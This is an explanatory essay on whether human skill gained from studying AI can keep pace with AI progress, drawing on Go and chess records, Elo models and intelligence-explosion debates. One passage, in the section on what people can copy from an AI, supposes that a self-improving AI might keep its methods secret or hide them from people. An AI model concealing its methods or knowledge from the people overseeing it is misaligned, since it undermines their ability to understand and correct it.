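# Can human learning from AI keep pace with AI progress, and does it affect the path to general AI?

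## What it means for people to keep pace with AI

People who study or work with artificial intelligence (AI) often get better at what they do. AI systems also improve in that time, so a person can learn a great deal from AI and still fall further behind it. Professional players of the board game Go have faced this issue since March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. They have studied with similar programs ever since. The issue is newer in medicine, schoolwork and scientific research, and there is less evidence about it.

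Whether human skill can keep up also matters for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the mental work of skilled people. Anyone who predicts when machines will match skilled people has to assume how skilled those people will be by then. If people are learning from AI, the simplest assumption, that their skill will stay the same, may be wrong. People also build the machines, so what they learn could change when AGI arrives. They may have little time to learn, because human expertise usually takes years to build. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

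### Unaided skill, aided performance and the team

Unaided skill is what a person can do without using AI, as in an exam without a chatbot or a tournament game without an engine (a program that plays or analyses a board game). Aided performance is what the same person achieves while using AI. A human–AI team is a person and an AI working on one task, measured by their joint result. Chess players call such a team a centaur.

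Aided performance and a team's result can be the same number compared with different baselines. Suppose a doctor reads 80% of scans correctly alone, an AI reads 90% correctly alone, and the doctor using the AI reads 86% correctly. The doctor has gained six points from the tool, which helps patients whose doctor would otherwise work alone, but the team is four points worse than the AI by itself. We can't infer from these figures how well the doctor will read scans a year later when the system is down. The doctor's accuracy might have risen to 83% or fallen to 77%.

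*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pools the results of many earlier experiments, uses "human augmentation" for a team that beats the person alone and "human–AI synergy" for a team that beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Its follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), finds plenty of augmentation but, on average, no synergy. Across 1,955 measured effects, people with AI outscored people without it by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. But in the 171 cases, about one in eleven, where the experimenters also tested the AI alone, the team scored an average of 0.35 standard deviations below whichever was better, the person or the AI. Results varied enormously between studies, so neither average is a safe guide to a particular task. Because so few comparisons included the AI alone, a reader who sees "AI improved performance by a third" in a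 headline usually cannot tell whether the human contributed anything.

Research on the gap between aided and unaided performance predates today's AI. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon (1991) wrote that some changes in performance with educational computers occur only while people are using the tool, while others are more general and last longer. Aided and unaided performance can move in opposite directions. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* recounts a field experiment that gave high-school mathematics students unrestricted access to a tutor built on the language model GPT-4. Their practice scores rose, but their later scores without the tutor fell. A version with guardrails designed to promote learning largely avoided this harm, so the harm came from how students used the tool rather than from AI help in itself.

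Something similar may happen to experienced professionals, though the evidence is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews one observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. This looks like deskilling, the loss of unaided skill through reliance on a tool. Critics have pointed out that the study covered only nineteen doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' work did not fall significantly.

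The evidence is so lopsided for a practical reason, which is that aided performance is easy to record when the AI is already running. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) treats the immediate benefit of assistance as beyond dispute in randomized experiments. But none of the studies of general-purpose assistants it reviews links, at any meaningful scale, individuals' records of AI use to what they later remember and can do unaided. Companies have millions of logged conversations but no test results, and experimenters have test results for at most a thousand people.

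### Getting better, catching up and drawing level

"People are keeping up with AI" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that people are better than they used to be. A stronger claim is that the gap between people and AI has narrowed, and the strongest is that people perform as well as the AI of the day. Evidence for one of these claims is often presented as evidence for the next. Testing people twice is enough to show that they have improved, but showing that the gap has narrowed also requires testing the AI twice, on the same scale.

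Chess has such a scale. The Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts how two players will fare against each other. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the standard formula, which in its simplest form is

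expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal ratings make d zero and the expected score 0.5. With a lead of 400 points the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. That could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws; the formula does not separate the two. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses a printed table in its rating regulations that differs slightly from the formula and has 0.92 for the same lead.

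In a hypothetical example that assumes people and engines are rated on the same scale, a player rated 2500 studies for a year with an engine rated 3000. The player gains 100 points, while the engine's developers improve it by 200. The player is now at 2600 and the engine at 3200, so the gap has grown from 500 points to 600.

| Opponent | Player's expected score at the start | Player's expected score a year later |
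|---|---|---|
| The player's own earlier self | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| The engine as it was at the start | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| The engine of the day | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Every row is correct. The player has improved a good deal, would beat last year's version of themselves more often than not, and can expect nearly twice the score against last year's engine. But the player will do worse than before against the current engine. If the engine had gained 50 points instead of 200, the gap would have narrowed to 450, and the player would still have no realistic chance in a match. If it had gained exactly 100, the player would have literally kept pace, and the gap would not have changed.

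Research findings that fit the middle row deserve some suspicion, because a fixed program is a convenient standard for measuring people. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one Go program, KataGo, to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, and found that the moves became significantly better after 2016. This is strong evidence that people improve, and it means that professionals have moved closer to KataGo. It does not show whether they have moved closer to the best program available in each year, since the programs were changing too.

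Ratings compare players only within a pool of opponents who play each other, so a grandmaster's FIDE rating and an engine's rating on a computer list are not directly comparable. Ratings can also change when nobody has learned anything. In March 2024 FIDE recalculated the ratings of players below 2000, and under the rule Milvang gives, a rating of 1500 became 1700.

### Handicaps

A further weakness, and a more important one here, is that a rating difference has no definite value when one side wins every game. FIDE calls the difference for a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and enters a notional 800 points. Matches on level terms between top humans and top engines come close to this, so they show that the engine is better but give very little indication of how much better.

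A handicap avoids this problem by giving the weaker side a head start. In chess, the stronger side may begin without one of its pieces, and in Go, the weaker player places extra stones on the board before the stronger one replies. If the organisers adjust the head start until the two sides win about equally often, its size measures the gap between them, and a shrinking handicap over the years would be evidence that the gap is narrowing.

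In July 2026, the South Korean player Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world, beat the Go program KataGo by two games to one in a match where he received a two-stone handicap. The handicap was worth about 17 points of territory, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報, 2026) reports that he started the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. Winning was an achievement against such an opponent, but it doesn't show that he is as strong as KataGo, because he started with such a large lead.

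Handicap results also depend on how the human plays and how much time each side has. A player with a lead can steer towards quiet positions and avoid the fights where the program is most dangerous, and 羊城晚报 describes human experts doing this against AI. The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns. The number of stones therefore measures the gap under one set of conditions, and more computing time for the program could change it.

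### How a program gets ahead of its teachers

A program is superhuman at a task when it is better than the best unaided people at it. Go programs such as KataGo reach this level through self-play rather than by learning from people, which might have limited them to roughly human level. The program starts with moves that are close to random. In each position, a neural network estimates who is likely to win and which moves are worth considering, and a search procedure uses those estimates to look ahead and choose a move. The program plays both sides of a very large number of games. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the moves the search ranked highest and to the actual results. A better network improves the search, which produces better games for the next round of training.

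Self-play works in Go because the opponent is always as strong as the learner and the rules settle who won, so no human has to know the right move. Results are harder to check outside games. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof about as reliably as it can score a game of Go, but it has no comparable way to check a diagnosis or a business plan. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) includes self-play among the main forms of AI self-improvement, and notes that when a model sets its own tasks, it remains an open problem whether those tasks are correct and whether the skill transfers to other tasks.

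### AGI, and how human learning could affect it

AGI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks. KataGo doesn't qualify, because it can do only one task, though at a superhuman level. The many definitions of AGI differ mostly in which people the AI has to match. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability, from reasoning to long-term memory. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) calls a system "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and "exceptional" at the 99th. Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything.

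These choices greatly affect forecast dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, attributes much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters to definitions. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Both dates look late by current forecasts, but the 69-year gap between them comes from the same survey. The report also defines "high-level machine intelligence" inconsistently, in one place as outperforming humans at every task and in another as doing most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower standard.

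*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects all comparisons with humans, arguing that human thinking is itself specialised and so a poor standard of generality. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. That may well be a better way to study machines, but judging whether people keep pace with AI still requires comparing the two.

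A comparison with humans needs to specify whether they can use AI. For AI research, Lifland and colleagues set the threshold at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers "with no AIs". A machine could pass that test even if a team of people and AI still did better than the machine alone.

Human learning could bear on the arrival of AGI by three routes:

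- It raises the bar that AI must pass, if the skilled people in the definition become more skilled.
- It makes AI researchers more productive, and so speeds up the work that leads to AGI.
- It changes the human knowledge on which developers train AI, through what people write, label and demonstrate.

Raising the standard for AGI would delay it, at least as a matter of definition, while more productive researchers would bring it forward. Changes in training data could delay or hasten it, depending on whether people who use AI produce better material or merely more of it. Weston and Foerster use "co-improvement" to mean people and AI raising each other's ability over time, and they argue that it would lead to superintelligence faster and more safely than AI improving itself alone. Their position paper does not measure how fast either approach would be.

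## Theoretical arguments about the two rates of learning

People were arguing about whether humans could keep up with AI before AI systems made it a practical question. Many of the arguments come from a debate about the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve its own design would become better at improving it, and so quickly outpace everyone else. Sceptics answered that other people would copy whatever the AI discovered. Neither side had much evidence, but their disagreement about how far people can adopt an AI's advances still matters.

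### What people can copy from an AI

Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2011) collected sceptics' objections in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and answered each in a few lines. One objection came from rwallace's post *The curve of capability*. Rwallace argued that humans left other species behind because useful genetic changes mostly do not pass between species. Engineers adopt each other's technology all the time, so rwallace thought a small group with a powerful AI would not stay ahead for long.

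Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, developed the idea further in *How far can AI jump*. She argued that to overtake the rest of the world for good, a group would need one very big jump, because a slight edge in growth is unlikely to last long enough by chance. No human invention has produced such a jump, which Grace attributes to people sharing information. Keeping secrets would not help the leader much. Someone who invented writing and told nobody would have only their own notes to read, and would soon know less than people who shared a writing system. Grace allowed for exceptions, such as a secret military project, or an AI that took only a few days to become as productive as everyone else combined, though she had seen no good evidence that growth would be that fast.

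In *Outside View of Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson notes that Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, which took up the same methods. Western Europe as a whole gained more on outsiders. Sharing methods therefore kept those who took part from falling far behind, so for AI it matters a great deal whether humans are in the position of Britain's neighbours or of the outsiders.

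Muehlhauser replied that engineers cannot take a powerful algorithm from an AI and install it in their own brains, and that a self-improving AI might not share its secrets anyway.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Grace and rwallace predict that no AI project will get far ahead of other projects, which have their own computers, while Muehlhauser's first reply is about human brains. Both could be right, because a dozen AI developers could stay roughly level by copying from one another while everyone's unaided skill fell further behind all the developers' systems.

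The strength of the first reply depends on the kind of advance. People can take up new ideas without surgery. A Go player who sees a program's new opening move can play it in the next tournament, and a mathematician can learn a method from a proof that a machine found. Tools transfer even more easily, because people can use them without understanding them. A better translation program improves its users' translations on the day it comes out, but it doesn't improve their own knowledge of the language.

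People can learn many of an AI's conclusions, but they can't acquire the speed, memory and ability to be copied that help it reach new ones. A professional can learn a program's opening but cannot examine thousands of positions before choosing the next move, and so has less to go on once the opponent plays something unexpected. Each professional also has to learn the opening separately, whereas a copy of the program already has it. Muehlhauser rightly lists speed and copyability among the advantages of being digital, and imagines a machine that gathers experience through billions of sub-agents and passes the lessons to all of them almost at once.

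His second reply is weaker where the AI's work is visible. For example, people can copy a Go program's moves without its cooperation. But an AI could hide methods that don't show in its results. Grace's argument that secrecy slows down whoever keeps the secret applies less well to such an AI than to a lone inventor of writing, because an AI with a million copies has many readers for its notes.

### A simple model of the gap

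The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are made up. Suppose AI gains g points of skill a year, on a scale such as the Elo rating, and people learn enough to close a fraction k of the gap each year. Then

next year's gap = this year's gap + g − k × (this year's gap)

The gap stops changing when people gain as many points in a year as AI does. That happens when k times the gap equals g, so the gap settles at g/k. If k is 0.2, an AI that gains 50 points a year ends up 250 points ahead, and one that gains 100 ends up 500 ahead. In both cases people eventually improve as fast as the AI but never catch up. By the Elo formula, they would then score about 19% against the first AI and 5% against the second.

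The table gives the gap in points when people and AI start level and k is 0.2.

| Assumption | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gains 50 points a year | 168 | 223 | 247 |
| AI gains 100 points a year | 336 | 446 | 494 |
| AI gains 100 points in the first year and 10 more in each later year than in the one before | 418 | 723 | 1,247 |
| AI gains 100 points a year, and people can gain no more than 300 in total | 336 | 700 | 1,700 |

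When g keeps rising, the gap never levels off. In the third row it ends up growing by about 50 points a year, even though people learn more each year than the year before. A ceiling on human skill is worse, because once people reach it, the gap grows by everything the AI gains. They reach it in the seventh year, and until then they progress exactly as in the second row. An observer therefore couldn't tell from several years of steady human improvement whether a ceiling lay ahead.

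If AI stopped improving, people would catch up fairly quickly. A gap of 500 points would shrink to 256 after three years and to 54 after ten.

The assumption that people learn more when they are further behind is generous. There is more to learn from a stronger program, but a beginner probably doesn't learn ten times as much from an opponent ten times as far ahead. If people could absorb at most 60 points' worth of new skill a year and an AI gained 100, the gap would grow by at least 40 points every year, however much there was to learn from the AI.

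People disagree about whether g will keep rising. Antigonus, a commenter on lukeprog's post, pointed out that a cleverer designer can probably build any given AI more easily, but each step up may not get easier, because the steps may get harder too. An AI with an IQ of 180 might be much better than a human at building one with an IQ of 190, and still take longer to do it than humans took to build the AI with an IQ of 180.

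Economists have had a model of this kind for sixty years. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain how quickly businesses take up new techniques. They wrote T for the best technology that exists in theory and A for the technology in actual use. T grows at a constant rate λ, and A catches up at a speed that depends on the distance between them:

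rate of change of A = Φ × (T − A)

Φ takes the place of k and is larger when managers are better educated. In the long run A also grows at the rate λ, so λA = Φ(T − A), which rearranges to A = Φ/(Φ + λ) × T. Practice therefore settles at a fixed fraction of the frontier, and the gap closes only if the frontier stops advancing. If Φ is 0.2, practice settles at 91% of the frontier when the frontier advances by 2% a year, and at half when it advances by 20% a year.

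Nelson and Phelps concluded that the return to education is higher when technology advances faster. In their model, education has no return when technology stands still, because everyone eventually reaches the frontier. By the same reasoning, learning from AI could become more valuable as AI gets further ahead of people. Their evidence came from American farmers, among whom the better educated tended to adopt new methods earlier. They acknowledged that this might be partly because the better-educated farmers came from prosperous, progressive families.

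The model fits aided performance better than unaided skill, because a farmer can buy better seed without knowing how to breed it. Nelson and Phelps also assume that the frontier advances at the same rate whatever happens in practice. But people build AI, so what they learn may push the frontier forward, as advocates of co-improvement hope. Suppose AI gains 50 points a year by itself, plus half of whatever people gain that year, with k still at 0.2. Both then end up gaining 100 points a year instead of 50, but the gap settles at 500 points instead of 250.

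### Whether human ability includes its tools

Unaided human skill plausibly has a ceiling, since brains are not getting bigger and people still need sleep. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that human ability as a whole has any such limit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people have always gained it from technology. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. They are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. On this view, AI is one more tool and is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who are using it.

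*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes a similar distinction. It uses "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the broader ability to solve problems, including with artefacts. The distinction is useful because Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is much more plausible for techne than for intelligence.

They make an exception for speed. Speed is why machines beat people so thoroughly at chess, and why a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. But they think few real tasks are like chess. When a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part with a narrow system and leave people in charge of the whole. In many other areas, chance limits how well anyone can do, and they think people are already close to that limit. They name political forecasting and persuading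 people to act against their own interests as tests of this prediction.

If chance limits how well anyone can do a task, it limits the AI too. In the model, the AI's yearly gain would then fall towards zero as it approached that limit, and people would close the gap.

The tools argument makes keeping pace too easy. If human ability includes the AI, people cannot fall behind it, because every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in them. In the chess example, a player who always accepts the program's move plays exactly as well as the program but contributes nothing, and most people would not say that this player had kept up. Comparing a person using AI with the AI alone would show whether the person adds anything. The person using AI may well do worse, for instance by overruling the AI when it is right.

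Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give another reason for doubt. If a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, they write, much of the benefit of automation disappears. Either the person ends up approving decisions without scrutiny or a less careful competitor wins. They favour other kinds of control, such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and they expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. This is a reasonable account of how people could stay in charge, but they could do so without keeping pace with AI, just as a manager can direct engineers whose work the manager could not do.

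As machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Automation therefore changes which work is valuable, so if AGI means a system that can do all economically valuable work, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the target to keep moving away. People's ability to learn new jobs would then postpone AGI without slowing AI progress.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI that improves itself would overcome all of these limits. The project's forecasters expect this self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that arguments about what AI "can't possibly do" become irrelevant. This prediction does not show that the tools argument is wrong about today's AI. The underlying disagreement is about whether people will keep contributing something that AI lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor think they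 will, while the forecasters think AI will soon be able to do without them.

### Brains and civilisation

In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, institutions and other people. A clever person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and an AI with a superhuman brain would be held back by its surroundings in the same way. He thought that civilisation, rather than any individual, could build an AI smarter than people, and that it would absorb each new AI as it has absorbed earlier tools. He expected progress to stay roughly linear, because whenever one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

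The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned entirely by playing against itself. Human knowledge of Go fits what Chollet had in mind, since it is held in game records and by teachers, and no single person could have invented it. AlphaGo Zero started from nothing and surpassed all of that knowledge in three days.

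Yudkowsky also pointed to a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, won against thousands of people who discussed their moves online and were led by four chess masters. He argued that thousands of brains do not add up to a brain thousands of times as good, because people can exchange ideas only through slow speech and writing. An AI could have fast connections to its own tools. One game is weak evidence, and people can work together better than they do on an internet forum, but the point about slow communication does not depend on the game.

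AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence against the claim that a single system can never outdo an accumulated culture. It is a weaker guide to how long this would take in other fields, because Go has exact rules that a computer can simulate millions of times. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaGo Zero with self-driving cars, which also improve in a loop of driving, collecting data and driving better. That loop took more than two decades, because a car that learns from its mistakes on real roads can kill people. Yudkowsky grants that an AI would need some experience of the world, but says nobody has shown that it would need a lot. It also hasn't been shown that a little would be enough, and the amount surely differs between fields.

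Chollet and Yudkowsky agree more about human learning than they seem to. Chollet observed that as science grows, training takes longer and each researcher masters a narrower field. Yudkowsky accepted this and explained that every newborn has to start from scratch. Chollet took the pattern as a sign that all self-improving systems slow down, while Yudkowsky saw it as a defect of brains that machines need not share. On either reading, the rate at which people catch up may fall as there is more to learn, and in the model a falling k widens the gap even if AI's own progress is steady.

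Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about whether human brains limit AI research. Chollet wrote that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky found this astonishing, and asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but their computers were no faster. He guessed that progress might speed up fifty-fold rather than a thousand-fold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments. If faster thinking would help even a fraction that much, better-trained researchers should help somewhat too.

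### Enhancing human brains

Muehlhauser's objection that people can't install an algorithm in their heads might not hold forever. Some people hope to change the brain through drugs, genetics or brain–computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" to the title question of *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

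They compare enhanced humans with cyborg horses. With enough technology, someone could build a part-mechanical horse as fast as a racing car. But cars were easier to build. When the Model T appeared in 1908, nobody could have built such a horse, even with a programme begun twenty years earlier.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue against relying on brain–computer interfaces. Screens already deliver information to the brain very efficiently, because the visual system is good at taking in words. To do better, an interface would have to connect new knowledge with a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are a long way from knowing how the brain stores either. A keyboard and mouse are also hard to improve on for anyone who can use them. Even a perfect interface might not be enough. If a person could download experiences and run ten computers by thought, they write, an AI could do the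 same ten thousand times faster with a million computers. They add that a partial understanding of how brains store knowledge might help AI researchers before it helped anyone else.

Defenders of enhancement reply that engineers could in principle replace neurons with circuits that do the same work, and then improve the circuits. The most ambitious version is uploading, or running a copy of a person's mind on a computer. In the comments on *The curve of capability*, one contributor liked the idea of tying human thought to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. The exchange also included the example of a person with an IQ of 150 whose uploaded mind ran a million times faster than normal, which would be as dramatic as any intelligence explosion.

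Uploading would answer Muehlhauser's objection, since an uploaded mind could run faster and copy itself, but not the objection about horses. The technology would have to arrive before AI got far ahead, and AI is much closer to working than uploading is. A sped-up copy's success also might not count as people keeping pace, since everyone else would still be thinking at the usual speed.

In the model, a smaller enhancement, such as an interface that doubled people's rate of catching up (from a k of 0.2 to 0.4), would halve the final gap from 500 points to 250. Another, raising the human ceiling from 300 points to 600, would let people keep improving for about four more years.

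Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless want humanity to pursue enhancement. They hope smarter people could find a way out of the danger they think AI poses, but they say enhancement is no substitute for halting AI research. In 2011, a commenter on lukeprog's post proposed much the same combination, with a ban on superintelligent AI and all effort going into raising human intelligence instead. The two policies fit together because, in the model, slowing AI down also narrows the gap. Governments can at least attempt to slow AI with existing technology.

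### How fast research effort grows

Individual skill is only part of the comparison, because ten thousand competent researchers can do things that one brilliant researcher can't. Grace (2026) starts from this point in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* and calls AI "the industrialization of cognitive labor". Until recently, nearly all useful thinking came from human brains, so it was expensive and slow to expand.

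In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year and AI research effort by at least 25-fold a year. They get the AI figure by multiplying the yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given ability (about ten-fold) by the yearly growth in the computing power available to run models (about 2.5-fold). Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many AI researchers each year at the same level of ability. The estimate leaves out any gains in that ability.

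From these rates they conclude that AI effort is growing about 600 times faster than human effort. This multiple comes from dividing a yearly increase of 2,400% by one of 4%, and it is correct, but it depends on how growth is measured. AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every eighteen years, so measured by doubling time AI effort is growing roughly 80 times faster, which is still a very large difference.

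Critics object that the comparison counts AI's better chips and algorithms but leaves out what human researchers learn each year and the better computers and software they get. The objection is fair, but correcting for it would not change the comparison much. Even if learning and better tools doubled every researcher's output every year, which would be extraordinary, human effort would grow only about two-fold a year, compared with 25-fold for AI.

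A more serious objection is that the trends may not last. They also depend on one another, since investors would probably buy fewer chips if algorithms stopped improving. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for much of this. In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows five-fold a year in the decade after it matches human effort, or about ten million-fold in total. They estimate that a 600-fold increase would be enough to fit a century's technological progress into ten years. They give roughly even odds that AI working on its own software would produce accelerating progress, in which case g in the model would keep rising.

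The calculation also assumes that AI effort can replace human effort. If it can't do so fully, human learning becomes important again. Suppose AI can do 80% of the work in a research project instantly, while people do the remaining 20% at their usual pace. The project will go five times as fast, however many AI researchers there are. If the people then learn to do their share in half the time, it will go ten times as fast. Gains in human skill therefore speed up the whole project as long as some essential part of it needs people, but make almost no difference once no part does.

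MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and slow trials would hold research back, and they add a further factor of ten to the effort required. But they argue that fields such as mathematics need few experiments and that AI could design better ones in other fields. They are less hopeful that people could keep up. They compare a century of change in a decade to living through the last hundred years awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, with as much to learn as before in a tenth of the time.

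## Game records: how Go and chess players changed after superhuman programs

The simple model of the gap used a made-up value for k, the fraction of the gap that people close each year. Professional Go probably offers the best data for estimating k. Players have recorded their games for centuries, superhuman programs became available to them suddenly, and tournament rules forbid them to consult a program during play. If their moves were better in 2019 than in 2015, their unaided skill had improved.

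### How an engine grades a human move

To find out whether professionals as a group have improved, researchers have an engine grade their moves. Tournament results can't show this, because if everyone improves at the same rate, nobody's winning percentage changes.

Researchers give the engine a position from a recorded game, and it estimates the player's chance of winning after the best move it can find and after the move the player made. If the estimates are 54% and 51%, the player gave up three percentage points. Shin and colleagues subtract this loss from 100, so the move scores 97. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses a negative number instead, so the same move scores −3 and a perfect move scores 0. Researchers can compare a game from 1955 with one from 2020 because the same engine evaluated both.

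Modern professionals study with the same kind of engine that researchers used to grade their moves. Shin and colleagues graded with KataGo, and Choi and colleagues with a similar free program, Leela Zero. A player who copied an engine's mistake could therefore get full marks for it. This probably doesn't distort the results much, because engines that beat every human on level terms mostly choose better moves. However, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) caution in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* that some arrangements of stones systematically mislead the engines.

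Winning chances are also a poor measure once a game is nearly decided. A player who is 98% sure to win can waste several points of territory and still be 97% sure to win. The method therefore works best early in the game, when the result is open.

### Seventy years of professional moves

For each of the 5.8 million moves in their archive, Shin and colleagues had KataGo simulate 10,000 possible continuations, 58 billion in all. They then estimated the quality of play in each year from 1950 to 2021, adjusting for which players were active so that a few strong newcomers would not look like general progress.

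The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose steeply after 2016, although the researchers had expected gradual improvement before AI. A small exception came in the 1980s, when the first ten moves of the game got slightly better and then worse again. The researchers suggest that players may have found better openings then and dropped them without realising how good they were.

This result is striking because professional Go had strong schools, rich tournaments and a large literature throughout the period. But it covers only the first 60 moves of each game, and many games last for more than 200, so professionals could have become much better at endgames between 1950 and 2016 without affecting these figures.

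Shin and colleagues also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the archive had played before. This move naturally comes later as the archive grows, because more sequences are already in it. After 2016 it started to come earlier, so players were leaving known sequences sooner.

The table uses their regression to compare the average quality of novel and familiar moves. The values are percentage points of winning chance, relative to a familiar move played before AI.

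| Kind of move | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AI, novel moves were on average about 0.6 points worse than known ones. Afterwards, the gap was only about 0.1 points. Both kinds of move improved, but novel moves improved nearly twice as much. Shin and colleagues think AI may have encouraged players to experiment and that this made them better, though they leave open whether novelty caused the improvement or merely came with it.

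### The years around the first public engine

Professional Go players could not learn directly from AlphaGo in 2016, because DeepMind published a paper about it but did not release the program. In February 2017, an update to a free program called Leela gave them their first engine better than any human. Choi and colleagues examined 749,190 moves that 1,241 professionals played before and after this update, from 2015 to 2019. Their main analysis covers the first 30 moves of each game.

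Before the release, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards the loss was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of 30.5%. A player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so the losses add up to about 37 points before the release and 26 after it, although the opponent's losses largely cancel them out. Moves that lost ten points or more became about a third less common, and the worst mistake in each game shrank by about a fifth.

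The improvement was gradual. Before the release, quality was rising by only 0.007 points a quarter. Afterwards it rose by an additional 0.116 points a quarter, and by the end of 2019 the gain had reached about 1.3 points, nearly half of the original loss. Closing nearly half of a gap in just under three years means closing about a fifth of what remains each year, so k is roughly 0.2, which happens to be the value in the made-up example.

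That number should not be applied to Go as a whole, let alone to other fields. It describes openings, which are the easiest part of the game to study at home, and it comes from a period when players could consult a far stronger program for free, as often as they liked. Choi and colleagues also measured the gap against a single version of Leela Zero, from May 2020, so the benchmark stayed fixed while engines kept improving.

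Beheim (2025) notes in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while DeepMind reported 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero in 2017. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. Nobody has tested this estimate in actual games, and it depends on a chain of matches between programs. A professional could play far better opening moves than in 2015 and still have no realistic chance of beating AlphaGo Zero.

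### Who improved most

All professional Go players got access to the new engines at about the same time, and nobody recorded who used them. Choi and colleagues therefore had no group of professionals who went without AI, and instead compared groups that probably used it to different degrees.

Players under about 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points a move more than older players, though the two groups had followed similar paths before the release. Players in China and South Korea also improved more than players in Japan, where AlphaGo never played a match and people searched for it online far less. An expert the researchers interviewed thought Japanese players were slower to take up engines partly because they see Go as an art. Since older and Japanese players used engines too, these comparisons probably understate the effect of AI.

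The differences could have other explanations, such as younger players learning faster from anything. But the improvement began just after the release, when players' moves also started to match the engine's first choice more often. It is hard to think of anything else that would have caused both changes so suddenly.

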